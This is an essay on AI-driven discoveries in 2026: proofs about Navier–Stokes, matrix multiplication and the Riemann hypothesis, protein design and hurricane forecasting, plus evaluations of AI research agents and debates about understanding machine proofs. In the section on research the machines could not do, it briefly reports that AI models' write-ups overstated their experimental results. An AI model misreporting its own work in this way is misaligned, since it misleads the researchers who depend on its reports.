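Even if machines made discoveries quickly, people might be slow to use them. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI a transformative technology and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think it will transform society only as fast as people and organisations change. Two of them had earlier argued, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, that adoption lags decades behind invention in fields where mistakes are dangerous.

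Their example is medicine, where AI may find promising drugs much faster but clinical trials still take years. They do not treat such delays as permanent, and they want researchers to ask whether computer simulations could replace some tests and whether regulators could work differently. Amodei makes similar suggestions, so the two sides disagree more about how soon people will remove the obstacles than about what the obstacles are.

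Slow adoption delays the benefits of knowledge more than it delays knowledge itself. A civilisation could know how to cure a disease years before its hospitals offered the treatment. But organisations also control much of research. Universities decide who may use their equipment, ethics committees approve experiments on people, and governments pay for telescopes. A new laboratory designed around machines could avoid some of the delays this causes, but it would still need permission to test a drug.

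Kapoor and colleagues also question whether machines are close to doing all of a researcher's work. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on easily checked tasks and on open-ended ones, and report that expert reviewers rejected papers written by leading AI agents. MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument depends on this gap closing, because a machine that excelled only at checkable problems would leave people to choose the questions and judge the answers. In Benjamin Jones's model, those remaining tasks would limit how fast research advances.

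In recent forecasts, much depends on when machines take over such tasks. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses a weak-link model based on American economic history. It attributes about half of past growth to automation, according to a summary by Markus' Academy (*Past Automation and Future AI*, 2026). Automation helped mainly by replacing people, who improve slowly at a given task, with machines whose productivity has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster.

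In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) reads their paper as forecasting that AI will raise output by 4% by 2040, and that explosive growth may become visible some time after 2100. But in their fastest scenario, "Moore's Law Everywhere", the economy is growing by 13% a year by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by then, because he thinks automation will come sooner than Charles Jones is willing to consider.

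## What have machines found that people had not?

Between May and November 2026, AI systems settled several of the best-known open problems in mathematics. They also designed new proteins and improved hurricane forecasts, but failed at some research that people had already done. Machines can get further than people by working longer, knowing more subjects or working in larger numbers, and any of these would support the argument from quantity. To support the argument from quality, a machine must have had an idea that no person could form.

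The first major result of the year was on the unit distance problem, which is to find how many pairs among a given number of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. In May an OpenAI chatbot settled an 80-year-old conjecture about it in response to a straightforward query, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*. Experts called the method "clever" and "elegant", so they evidently understood the idea.

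### A fluid that speeds up without limit

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids. Engineers use them to design aircraft, and forecasters use them to predict the weather. For about 90 years nobody knew whether a smooth flow could develop a singularity, where its speed grows without limit in a finite time. Real fluids can't do this, so at a singularity the equations would stop describing them. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute included the question among seven problems, and offered a million dollars for solving each.

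On 8 September OpenAI published a proof that a singularity can occur. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a vortex that starts from fluid at rest, spirals inwards and stretches long and thin, shrinking as it speeds up. A smooth outside force drives it. Near the singularity, the terms for acceleration, pressure and viscosity all become enormous, and the force has to make up the difference between them. The hard part was making these terms cancel precisely enough to keep the force smooth.

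AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, did most of the work. OpenAI gave some groups of agents the versions of the problem in which flows always stay smooth, and gave others the versions in which flows break down. Nearly 100 agents had already spent about 50 hours on the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, and found a singularity that needs no outside force. OpenAI's researchers then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result. The researchers let the groups try different approaches before passing the most useful insights between them, which was much like the partial contact that worked best in Derex and Boyd's experiment.

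The successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once, and it finished 88 hours after the effort began. Another model then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a proof assistant that checks every step. If all 10,000 agents had worked for the full 88 hours, they would have put in 880,000 hours, or 440 years for a person who works 2,000 hours a year. No university could put 10,000 mathematicians on one problem for four days. The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens, roughly 100 billion words, which an expert typist would need almost 7,000 working years to type.

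The agents built on a method that people had devised. According to Scientific American, most experts had left the outside force out of the equations because they assumed it made no difference to whether a singularity could form. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid, thought the force might be the key. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes how they combined an infinite series of well-behaved flows into one that has a singularity. By 2023 they had done this for a version of the Euler equations, but only with a rough force, and the prize problem requires a smooth one. The agents found a way to make the force smooth. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, calls Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

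### Who deserves the credit?

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been extending the same method, using AI models from several companies, including OpenAI. By 22 August they had a computer-checked proof that the Euler equations can develop a singularity under a smooth force. OpenAI began its own effort on 1 September, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the prize problems.

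Buckmaster's statement appears to suggest that OpenAI's researchers or agents may have benefited from the work he and Alpöge did with its tools. OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw that work before its release, and it recognises the pair's priority on the forced Euler equations. In its announcement, OpenAI said it could not rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped to improve its models, but called this unlikely. *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (Live Science, 2026) also reports OpenAI's claim that Buckmaster's prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced the model. *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Axios, 2026) raises the wider question of whether researchers can safely use such tools for unpublished discoveries.

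The dispute affects how much of the final step the machines found alone, but either way the method came from Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, who had developed it over several years. The rumour may also have helped by suggesting that AI could now solve problems of this kind.

In November Buckmaster and Alpöge used AI heavily to prove that the Navier–Stokes equations can develop a singularity without any outside force. With Matei Coiculescu they also wrote a readable proof of the same result for the Euler equations. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that the Navier–Stokes proof follows one of the paths that experts expected. A computer builds an approximate flow that repeats its own shape at ever smaller scales, and the proof then shows that an exact solution lies close to it. People had worked out this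 plan, but nobody had managed to carry it out.

### Hundreds of results at once

On 6 October OpenAI released a collection of machine-generated mathematics. *This is normal bad work* (Huiberts, 2026) counts 372 results in 719 files. The results ranged from geometry to theoretical computer science, and few mathematicians could do original work in more than one or two of these fields. This is the clearest case of a machine exceeding the human limit on breadth.

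Huiberts complains that the files fail to credit earlier ideas, contain serious errors and are extremely hard to follow. OpenAI later withdrew three manuscripts in algebraic geometry, none of them checked in Lean, because of a sign error. Huiberts also argues that experts would soon have found similar results with or without AI, and that ChatGPT users had already found some of them.

If she is right, the October release contained only discoveries that people would have made later anyway. In Ord's terms, it would be an advance rather than a gain. That is plausible for many of the results, but one concerned a problem that computer scientists had worked on for more than fifty years.

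### The exponent that was not 2

Computers constantly multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers. Multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices the usual way takes about *n*³ multiplications of individual numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found how to multiply two 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying his method repeatedly to larger matrices lowers the exponent from 3 to about 2.81. The table shows how much the work grows when *n* doubles.

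| Method | Exponent | Growth in work when *n* doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Usual method | 3 | 8 times |
| Strassen, 1969 | 2.81 | 7 times |
| Best method in 2024 | 2.371 | 5.2 times |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | 2.25 | 4.8 times |
| What many researchers expected | 2 | 4 times |

The exponent of matrix multiplication can't be lower than 2, because the product of two *n* × *n* matrices has *n*² entries. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, describes how quickly people took up OpenAI's faster method. Rafael Pass found an independent proof that it works, and other researchers extended it to more kinds of number. Shpilka (2026), in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*, wrote out the full algorithm before the end of October.

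On 24 November OpenAI released a proof that no method can beat 9/4. If some algorithm did, it could be used to compress a certain kind of network, which tests whether all the words in a list are different, and then to compress the result again and again. But a separate argument shows that such networks have a minimum size. Repeated compression would eventually take them below it, so the algorithm can't exist.

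In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) writes that this shocked him more than the answer. He had never expected a proof that the exponent is above 2 to be much easier than settling whether P equals NP, the most famous open problem in his field. He had often heard colleagues say they were extremely confident that the exponent was 2, although he knew of no strong argument for it. Researchers who were that confident had little reason to look for a proof that it was higher, so expectations may have held people back as much as ability did. The same evening, OpenAI also settled how many steps it takes to split a signal into its frequencies, and showed that the standard method from the 1960s is not the fastest possible.

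### An old trick and a new algorithm

The determinant and the permanent are two ways of turning a square table of numbers into a single number. Both use every possible choice of one entry from each row, with no two from the same column, and multiply the entries in each choice together. The permanent adds all these products, while the determinant adds half of them and subtracts the other half. Computers can calculate determinants quickly. In the late 1970s Leslie Valiant conjectured that permanents are much harder, with the number of additions and multiplications needed growing faster than any fixed power of the table's size.

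Anthropic and OpenAI both released proofs of Valiant's conjecture on 23 November. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, notes that the two look similar and that both end with diagonalisation, which he calls "the oldest trick in the book". Georg Cantor used it in the nineteenth century to show that no list can contain every endless string of digits. Given any such list, he constructed a string that differs from the first string in its first digit, from the second in its second digit, and so on. The new string differs from every string on the list, so the list is incomplete.

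Mathematicians had built a research programme, geometric complexity theory, around a closely related question, but neither proof uses it. They already knew about diagonalisation, but had not found the steps needed to apply it here. If the two companies worked independently, their proofs might be similar because any wide enough search would find this route, or because models trained on much the same mathematics tend to search in the same places.

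Willison (2026) recalls that in June Tao described a future of "big mathematics", in which people would keep the creative parts of a problem and AI would do most of the technical work. These roles were reversed in a November paper by Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song, which presented a faster way to find the network with the lowest total weight that connects a set of points, a problem open for decades. They say that AI generated the main ideas with almost no help from them, and that they then checked and simplified those ideas.

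### Proteins and hurricanes

OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026) reports that the company's general-purpose models designed new proteins by reasoning and writing code. Specialised biology models usually do this work. In laboratory tests, proteins based on the designs showed signs of binding to all five targets, though specialised models helped supply sequences and choose candidates. About 11% of the designs bound, according to UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (2026).

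An 11% success rate can be good enough for protein designs that a laboratory can test cheaply. If each design had an independent 11% chance of working, testing twenty would give a 90% chance of finding at least one that worked. Binding is only an early step towards a useful drug, and the later steps take much longer to test.

*AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (AFP, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's hurricane model makes three-day forecasts that are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) found that up to early September its forecasts of storms' paths beat the official ones by as much as 30% at five days. The model learned from far more past weather than a forecaster could study, and it relates far more variables than the four or five that were too many for Halford's academics.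 Still, it produces forecasts rather than a theory of storms, and people already have accurate equations for the atmosphere, so its success doesn't show that there is some truth about hurricanes that no human mind could hold.

### Research that the machines could not do

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested whether AI models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had never seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that the best attempt, by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, despite thousands of dollars' worth of computing for experiments. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results.

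Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, set a more open-ended test. They gave each of two agents the central question of a different unpublished paper, six days, $3,000 to run the model, and computing power for experiments. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions. They rejected both, scoring one 2 and the other 1 on a scale from 1 to 6.

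The agents did all the engineering themselves, including hundreds of experiments, although most of the researchers surveyed beforehand expected errors that the agents could not fix. The agents didn't lack ideas, since their first hypotheses resembled the authors' own, but they dropped the most ambitious ones after small, weak tests. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five. Both agents ended with more than half of their model budget unspent.

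AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human experts later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again. So the agents' main weakness was in making judgements that experienced researchers make every week, such as when an idea deserves a better test or when a paper is good enough.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew a machine had written what they read. Repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol produced much the same failures. But the models tested are weaker than the one that solved the Navier–Stokes problem, so the tests may be a poor guide to the strongest systems of December 2026.

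### Why it helps to have a checker

Suppose only one in 10,000 attempts at a problem succeeds. Someone who makes 50,000 attempts has a better than 99% chance of at least one success. A perfect checker would pick out only the correct answers. A checker that wrongly accepts 1% of bad answers would pass about 500 wrong answers along with about five right ones, and someone would have to sort through them. Large numbers of machines are therefore most useful when checking is easy and reliable.

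Checking also helps developers train models. A program can reward a model for each correct answer, millions of times, but nobody can yet do the same for good scientific taste. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable judge of research quality could bring quick progress. The AI reviewers in their study might be a start, but both papers were bad, so the study can't show whether the reviewers can tell good papers from bad or just reject everything.

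This explains much of the record. Lean can check a proof, a laboratory can test whether a protein binds, and forecasters can compare a hurricane forecast with the actual storm within days. In the Navier–Stokes case Lean was used only at the end, but mathematicians and machines can also check an ordinary written argument step by step. The explanation fits Epoch's test less well, because there a computer could measure how much each new training method helped. But a check also has to be quick and inexpensive, and each of these measurements required training a model, so the agents could make far fewer attempts than a mathematician with a pencil.

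Published successes also give too favourable a picture. OpenAI set its agents to work on all the open prize problems in September and announced a solution to one. Nobody can calculate the success rate of a company's machines without knowing how many problems the company tried.

### How much AI research do machines lead?

In a post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic (2026) estimates that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which may share Claude's blind spots, and Epoch's agents showed how readily models overstate results. The increase is probably real, since the same bias would have affected the February figure, but the exact percentage is not very reliable.

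Researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had deeper access to Anthropic. They found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. They thought AI's own contribution to research probably accounted for most of the speed-up. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration.

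Machines could double the pace of AI development even though they can't write an acceptable paper in the field, because much of the work consists of writing code, running experiments and raising scores on known tests, which they do well. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's view in June was that Claude could handle the incremental work between major changes of approach. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of their progress depends on such work and how much on open-ended research. The machines' ability at less technical work is also uneven. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested them on tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and the best models scored 65% on average.

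### Could people have had these ideas?

The results of 2026 show machines exceeding human limits by working faster than people, in greater numbers and across more fields. None of the results clearly shows an idea that people could not have formed.

A computer-checked theorem could not show cognitive closure in the strict sense, which requires that a mind would fail however long it tried. Given unlimited time, people could write out every possible string of symbols, starting with the shortest, and check each one by Lean's rules until they reached a proof. For a proof of 1,000 characters in an alphabet of 100 symbols, they might have to try 10²⁰⁰⁰ strings, which nobody would have time to do in practice.

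Someone who found a proof this way would have the right symbols without the idea behind them, so a defender of the argument from quality could say that people can't form that idea. OpenAI's proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication can't be below 9/4 is a good place to look for such an idea. It is 111 pages long, depends on other new papers and surprised people who had spent their careers on the subject. The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge produced with an AI model in November is even longer, and is another good place to look.

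Both use concepts that mathematicians already had. The matrix proof relies on sorting, networks and a geometric tripod with three equal arms, which is where the 9/4 comes from. Human researchers found their own proofs of October's faster method within weeks. By the end of November, no specialist had publicly assessed the proof that no faster method exists, which was then less than a week old.

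## Can people understand what machines discover?

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the best test so far of whether people can follow a machine's reasoning. Levent Alpöge found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude and released it on 20 November 2026 as 175,187 files of Lean code, about 17 million lines, without a paper. A day later mathematicians were confident that it was correct, but nobody, including Alpöge, fully understood it.

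### The hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which starts from an endless sum:

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + 1/4^*s* + …

Leonhard Euler had shown that this sum equals a product with one factor for each prime number, so the function carries information about how the primes are spread out. Riemann extended the function to complex numbers, and it equals zero at some of them. The zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on are easy to find. The hypothesis is that all the others lie on the line where the real part of *s* is ½ (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

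A formula estimates how many primes there are below any number *x*. For a trillion, it gives about 37.6 billion, which is about 38,000 too many. The Riemann hypothesis implies that the error never gets much larger than √*x*, so the formula gets roughly the first half of the digits right however large *x* is. One can think of the error as a sum of waves, one for each zero of the zeta function. A zero with real part *r* adds a wave that grows like *x*^*r*, so a zero with real part 0.6 would add a wave that eventually outgrew √*x*, however small it was at first.

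Alpöge's proof also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis for a family of related functions. These describe the primes in sequences such as 7, 17, 27, 37, where every number ends in 7.

### What Alpöge did and what Claude did

The hardest part of the proof is showing that, in certain long stretches of numbers, some weighted counts of primes never exceed their expected values by much more than √*x*. A stretch that began at a million would run to a billion. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide, explains how the rest of the proof follows from this limit. If a zero lay to the right of Riemann's line, its wave would push a count past the limit in a late enough stretch, so there are no such zeros. Zeros come in mirror-image pairs across the line, so there are none to the left either.

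The method for proving the ceiling derives from one that Sergei Stepanov introduced in 1969 to count the solutions of certain equations. He built a polynomial that has a repeated zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if each solution is a zero repeated ten times, there can be at most ten solutions. The repeats make the limit tight, but repeated zeros have no obvious equivalent in the whole numbers.

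*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of combining two ideas from a simpler setting and guiding Claude to the matching situation for the primes. This led them to chains of "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Each lift serves as one repeat. Claude suggested using about √*x* of them, which would mean a million lifts for primes below a trillion. Alpöge thought this suggestion alone would make other mathematicians fall out of their chairs.

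He writes that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end, and that he has little mastery of some of the mathematics in the later steps. The work took six weeks and began with a result that OpenAI released on 6 October. A Quanta article cited in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) contrasts this long, expert-guided effort with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt.

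### Checking a proof that nobody has read

A computer can confirm that every step of a proof is valid, but people still have to make sure that it proves the right thing. A careless definition might turn a famous conjecture into something trivial. Eight days before the release, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published four questions to ask about any machine-made Lean proof, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answers all of them:

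- Does the formal statement match the hypothesis? It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, where experts had vetted it.
- Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it without errors.
- Does it prove that statement and no other? Two independent tools found an exact match.
- Could it exploit a bug in Lean? Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

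Two of those checkers come with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false argument. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, adds that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. An independent checker checked all 1,484,729 definitions and results behind them and found no errors. Human referees could not have given evidence this strong for an argument of this length, because they would have missed things.

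### From 17 million lines to 76,000

Alpöge wrote that a version of the proof in ordinary mathematical language ran to more than 250,000 pages and was too unreadable to post, but he later called that figure a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the true length as about 60,000 pages. The code is no easier to read. Its 17 million lines would take 97 years to read at one line a minute, eight hours a day. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks the code is probably longer than all the Lean code people have ever written.

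Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, wrote a 164-page guide with the help of AI models by the next day, and a 265-page version by the day after. The guide covers only Riemann's original function. It derives the hypothesis from the ceiling, and reduces the ceiling to thirteen further hypotheses in classical language, none of which it proves outright. A reader can therefore follow the end of the argument but has to rely on the code for the hardest part.

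On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a rewritten Lean proof of the same theorems. One edition has about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original, and it passed all the same kinds of check. Reading it at a line a minute would take about five months. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that on 1 December hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a lecture theatre in Cambridge to hear Thorne, a number theorist there, discuss the proof.

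None of this is a full explanation yet, but it is rapid progress for eleven days. It also suggests that most of the original length had little to do with the difficulty of the ideas. Alpöge guessed that most of it was unnecessary.

Mathematicians don't yet know how new the ideas are. In March, before the proof, Terence Tao said that one would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, the neuroscientist Zador writes that as far as mathematicians can tell, no new type was necessary. He compared five proofs by sorting their Lean files into 35 fields of mathematics. The Riemann proof spread over the equivalent of 12 fields, more than any of the others, and 29% of the links between its steps joined different fields. These figures are rough, because Zador is not a mathematician and a program sorted the files by the names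 of files and results. Still, they fit Tao's first impression that the proof draws on the full power of modern work in several areas.

So the proof seems hard for people because of its size and breadth. Few people know all the fields involved, but a group of specialists could divide the work, as the LIGO physicists did. That would make it another case of a machine exceeding people in quantity. The proof could still contain an idea that no specialist can grasp, but nobody has identified one.

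### What is a proof for?

In *After Math*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) distinguish two kinds of proof. A logical proof is a chain of valid steps that a machine could check. An intelligible proof gives mathematicians ideas they can grasp, discuss and use elsewhere. The two usually went together, because nobody could write a complicated logical proof without first understanding why the theorem was true. With AI, a proof can be logical without being intelligible. De Toffoli and Duede hold that a genuine proof must be both, and that a formal proof alone gives an answer rather than a solution. *After Math* makes this argument about Navier–Stokes, and their *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* extends it to the Riemann hypothesis.

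They don't think insight is enough either. In the 1970s William Thurston announced a major theorem about three-dimensional shapes without writing out a complete proof. Critics later complained that this held up other mathematicians, who could neither rely on the theorem nor earn much credit for proving it.

Thurston's reply to those critics is now the usual starting point for this debate. Sanderson (2026) recalls in *If math is more than proof* that Thurston rejected the question of what theorems mathematicians prove and asked instead how they advance human understanding of mathematics. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) says that one of his best theorems was easy to prove, and that the hard part was sensing that something like it should be true and finding the definitions to express it.

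On this view, the Lean proof of November lacks the understanding that mathematicians most wanted. Brian Conrad, a number theorist at Stanford, told The New York Times that it was "completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. Frank Calegari, a number theorist who blogs at Persiflage, disagrees in *Initial Thoughts on RH* (Persiflage, 2026). He too tells students that understanding is the goal, but he asks whether Alpöge should have thrown the proof away, and concludes, "Now the work on RH can begin."

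Borrowing a comparison from Daniel Litt, Calegari describes Alpöge as having found a book containing a proof in the Library of Babel and taken it off the shelf. He later agreed that this makes Alpöge sound too passive. In mathematics, a proof assistant provides a sure way to tell a correct proof from a persuasive but mistaken one, which readers in Dennett's version of the library lacked.

The two sides agree about what mathematicians have and lack, and part of their dispute is about who can claim to have a "proof". On the practical question, Calegari has the better case. Sernau could shorten the proof within five days only because Alpöge had released it. And people can already use the theorem. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) notes that mathematicians had proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true". In 1976, for instance, Gary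 Miller described a fast test for prime numbers that is always right if the generalised Riemann hypothesis holds. The test is now certain to work, whether or not anyone knows why the hypothesis is true.

In the terms used for quantum mechanics, people have representational access to the fact about the primes but little imaginative understanding of why it is true. They are in a weaker position than physicists, though, because they can apply the hypothesis but can't yet use the method of its proof on another problem.

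### Does explanation follow by itself?

Letovsky (2026) thinks that an opaque proof may have shorter, clearer equivalents, and that machines could search for them (*Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*). For example, a program might find a pattern of reasoning that occurs fifty times and turn it into a lemma. Letovsky proposes measuring a proof's comprehensibility mainly by its length, excluding concepts that readers already know.

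Sernau's rewriting supports the first idea but counts against using length as the measure. Its readable edition has about 300,000 lines, four times as many as the compact one. Past a certain point, shortening a proof removes what helps a reader. Sanderson describes this help as a "motivated explanation", in which a new definition appears only after the reader has met the problem it solves. The explanation may begin with a natural idea that turns out to be wrong. He doubts that any program could check such an explanation the way Lean checks a proof.

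Somebody also has to want to write the explanation. Bessis once announced a theorem on the last slide of a talk, hoping that a younger mathematician would work out the details. He now thinks that claiming the result removed anyone else's reason to do that work. Hundreds of people will study the Riemann hypothesis because it is famous, but the hundreds of lesser theorems that OpenAI released in October may not attract the same effort unless mathematicians adopt Sanderson's proposal to reward explanation as they have rewarded proof.

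### When the readable proof is not the checked one

OpenAI released its Navier–Stokes result in two forms, a written paper for people and a Lean version for computers. According to Torres's summary, *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. An AI model translated the argument into Lean, and a model doing this can fill a gap in the original or avoid it by using a different argument. The theorem is still true, since Lean accepted a proof of it, but the check doesn't show that the written argument is right. A mathematician who studies the written proof could therefore learn a step that fails.

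An AI model can write a smooth explanation of something the code does not do. The Riemann proof avoided this problem at first because it had no prose version, but the problem could arise as people use AI to help write guides. Readers can check an explanation by comparing it with the code one lemma at a time. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* makes this easier by linking every step to the Lean source. The comparison is still slow, and nobody can automate it completely, because it requires judging whether a sentence and a piece of code mean the same thing.

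### Teaching chess champions

Chess and Go players have faced machines stronger than themselves for longer than mathematicians have. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing only against itself, so it could develop ideas that no human player had used. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut and colleagues tried to extract some of these ideas and teach them to people.

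Researchers searched the internal activity of the chess program AlphaZero for patterns that distinguished the lines of play it chose from those it rejected. They kept a pattern only if it was more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones, and if a weaker version of the program could learn it from examples. Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated these patterns, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and attempted new positions based on the same patterns. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set.

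Four grandmasters are a very small sample, and some of their improvement may have come from practice, since no comparison group solved positions without seeing AlphaZero's answers. A more important limitation is that Schut and colleagues discarded any idea the weaker program could not learn. This probably removed any ideas that human players could not learn, so the experiment shows only that people can learn some machine ideas.

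### What Go players learned

In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Minkyu Shin and colleagues, 2023) compares how professionals played before and after the match, using more than 5.8 million moves from games between 1950 and 2021. For each move, a superhuman program estimated the player's chance of winning after that move and after the move the program would have chosen.

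The quality of play changed little for decades but improved markedly once superhuman programs appeared. Players also made more moves that nobody had recorded before in the same position, and those moves were better than earlier novel moves.

Some of this improvement could come from memorising moves without understanding them, like knowing a theorem without its explanation. Sukwoong Choi and colleagues analysed 749,190 professional moves and found that players improved most early in the game, where they can memorise the most. But the essayist Henrik Karlsson reports a calculation by Shin and colleagues that only about 40% of the improvement came from moves players could have copied from a program, and the rest came from better moves of their own. Choi and colleagues also found that younger players improved more, which suggests that a machine's ideas may spread partly as new players replace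 old ones.

Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. It found that KataGo often fails to detect the danger when an opponent slowly surrounds one of its groups with a large loop of stones. In 2023 the American amateur Kellin Pelrine learned this tactic and won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help. People had played against such programs for years without finding this weakness, but a good amateur could exploit it once a machine had found it.

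These studies make it likely that people can understand much of what machines discover once the machines have found it. But the best professionals still lose to the best programs. And an idea in chess or Go must have a visible effect on a small board within a few dozen moves, while the chain of reasoning in the Riemann proof may be a million steps long.

### Does a civilisation know what only its machines grasp?

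Suppose a machine had a theory of ageing that no person could follow, and used it to design drugs that worked in every trial. People would live longer, and that might be enough for medicine. It is less clear whether the civilisation would know why people age.

A book that nobody has read seems a poor example of knowledge, even if everything in it is true. The machine is more like a colleague, because it could answer questions, apply the theory to a new disease and notice when a result did not fit. Dennett's idea of distributed comprehension, which fits the LIGO team, doesn't obviously require every specialist to be human. If artificial minds are part of a civilisation, the civilisation can know what only they grasp, just as it now knows what only a few physicists grasp.

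But physicists can train students, and other physicists can catch their mistakes. People would depend on the machine that studies ageing in a way that they don't depend on any one physicist. If its operator switched it off, hospitals would still have the drugs, but nobody could develop the theory further. People have lost knowledge in the same way when the last people who understood a craft died.

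De Toffoli and Duede point out that mathematicians need not take a proof on trust, since in principle each reader can go through the steps alone. The proof checker Lean preserves part of this independence. Rubinstein published the scripts for his checks, so anyone with enough computing power can repeat them, though they must trust the software. A theory of ageing has no such checker, but people could test its predictions. If people cannot check, test or understand a machine's claim, they can only take it on trust, and that would hardly count as knowledge.

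### Knowledge that grows faster than people can learn

Yates suggests that if AI can generate huge numbers of proofs, mathematicians may be held back by how fast they can understand results rather than how fast they can produce them. Suppose the world's mathematicians can absorb 5,000 substantial results a year. Machines produce 5,000 in the first year, and their output doubles every year after that. After ten years, machines would have produced more than five million results, and people would have absorbed about 1% of them.

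This is less of a problem because people don't need most of those results. A good theory can replace thousands of separate facts, and machines could look for such theories as well as for new theorems. They could also choose what is worth learning. Nobody today understands more than a tiny part of what humanity knows, and nobody will as long as people take in only 10 bits a second.

Until now, though, someone has usually understood each part. Once that stops being true, a civilisation has to decide whether its machines may build on results that no person has understood. If people insist on understanding each step before the machines take the next one, even a million artificial mathematicians would advance mathematics little faster than their human readers could follow. If people don't insist, knowledge can grow as fast as the machines can produce and check it. People would learn what they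 could of it afterwards, much as professional Go players now study games between programs that would beat them.

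## Which limits would bind any mind?

Artificial mathematicians that did not wait for human readers would still face some limits. OpenAI has released a proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4, for instance, so no method can have a lower one. Logic, the theory of computation and physics all set limits of this kind, which a civilisation would face whatever sort of mind did its research.

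### Questions that no program can always answer

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no computer program can always tell whether other programs will eventually stop or run for ever. If such a program, H, existed, a programmer could use it to build another program, D, which takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program would stop when given its own text. D then runs for ever if H answers that the program would stop, and stops if H answers that it would run for ever. When D is given its own text, it does the opposite of what H predicts, so H is wrong at least once and no such program can exist.

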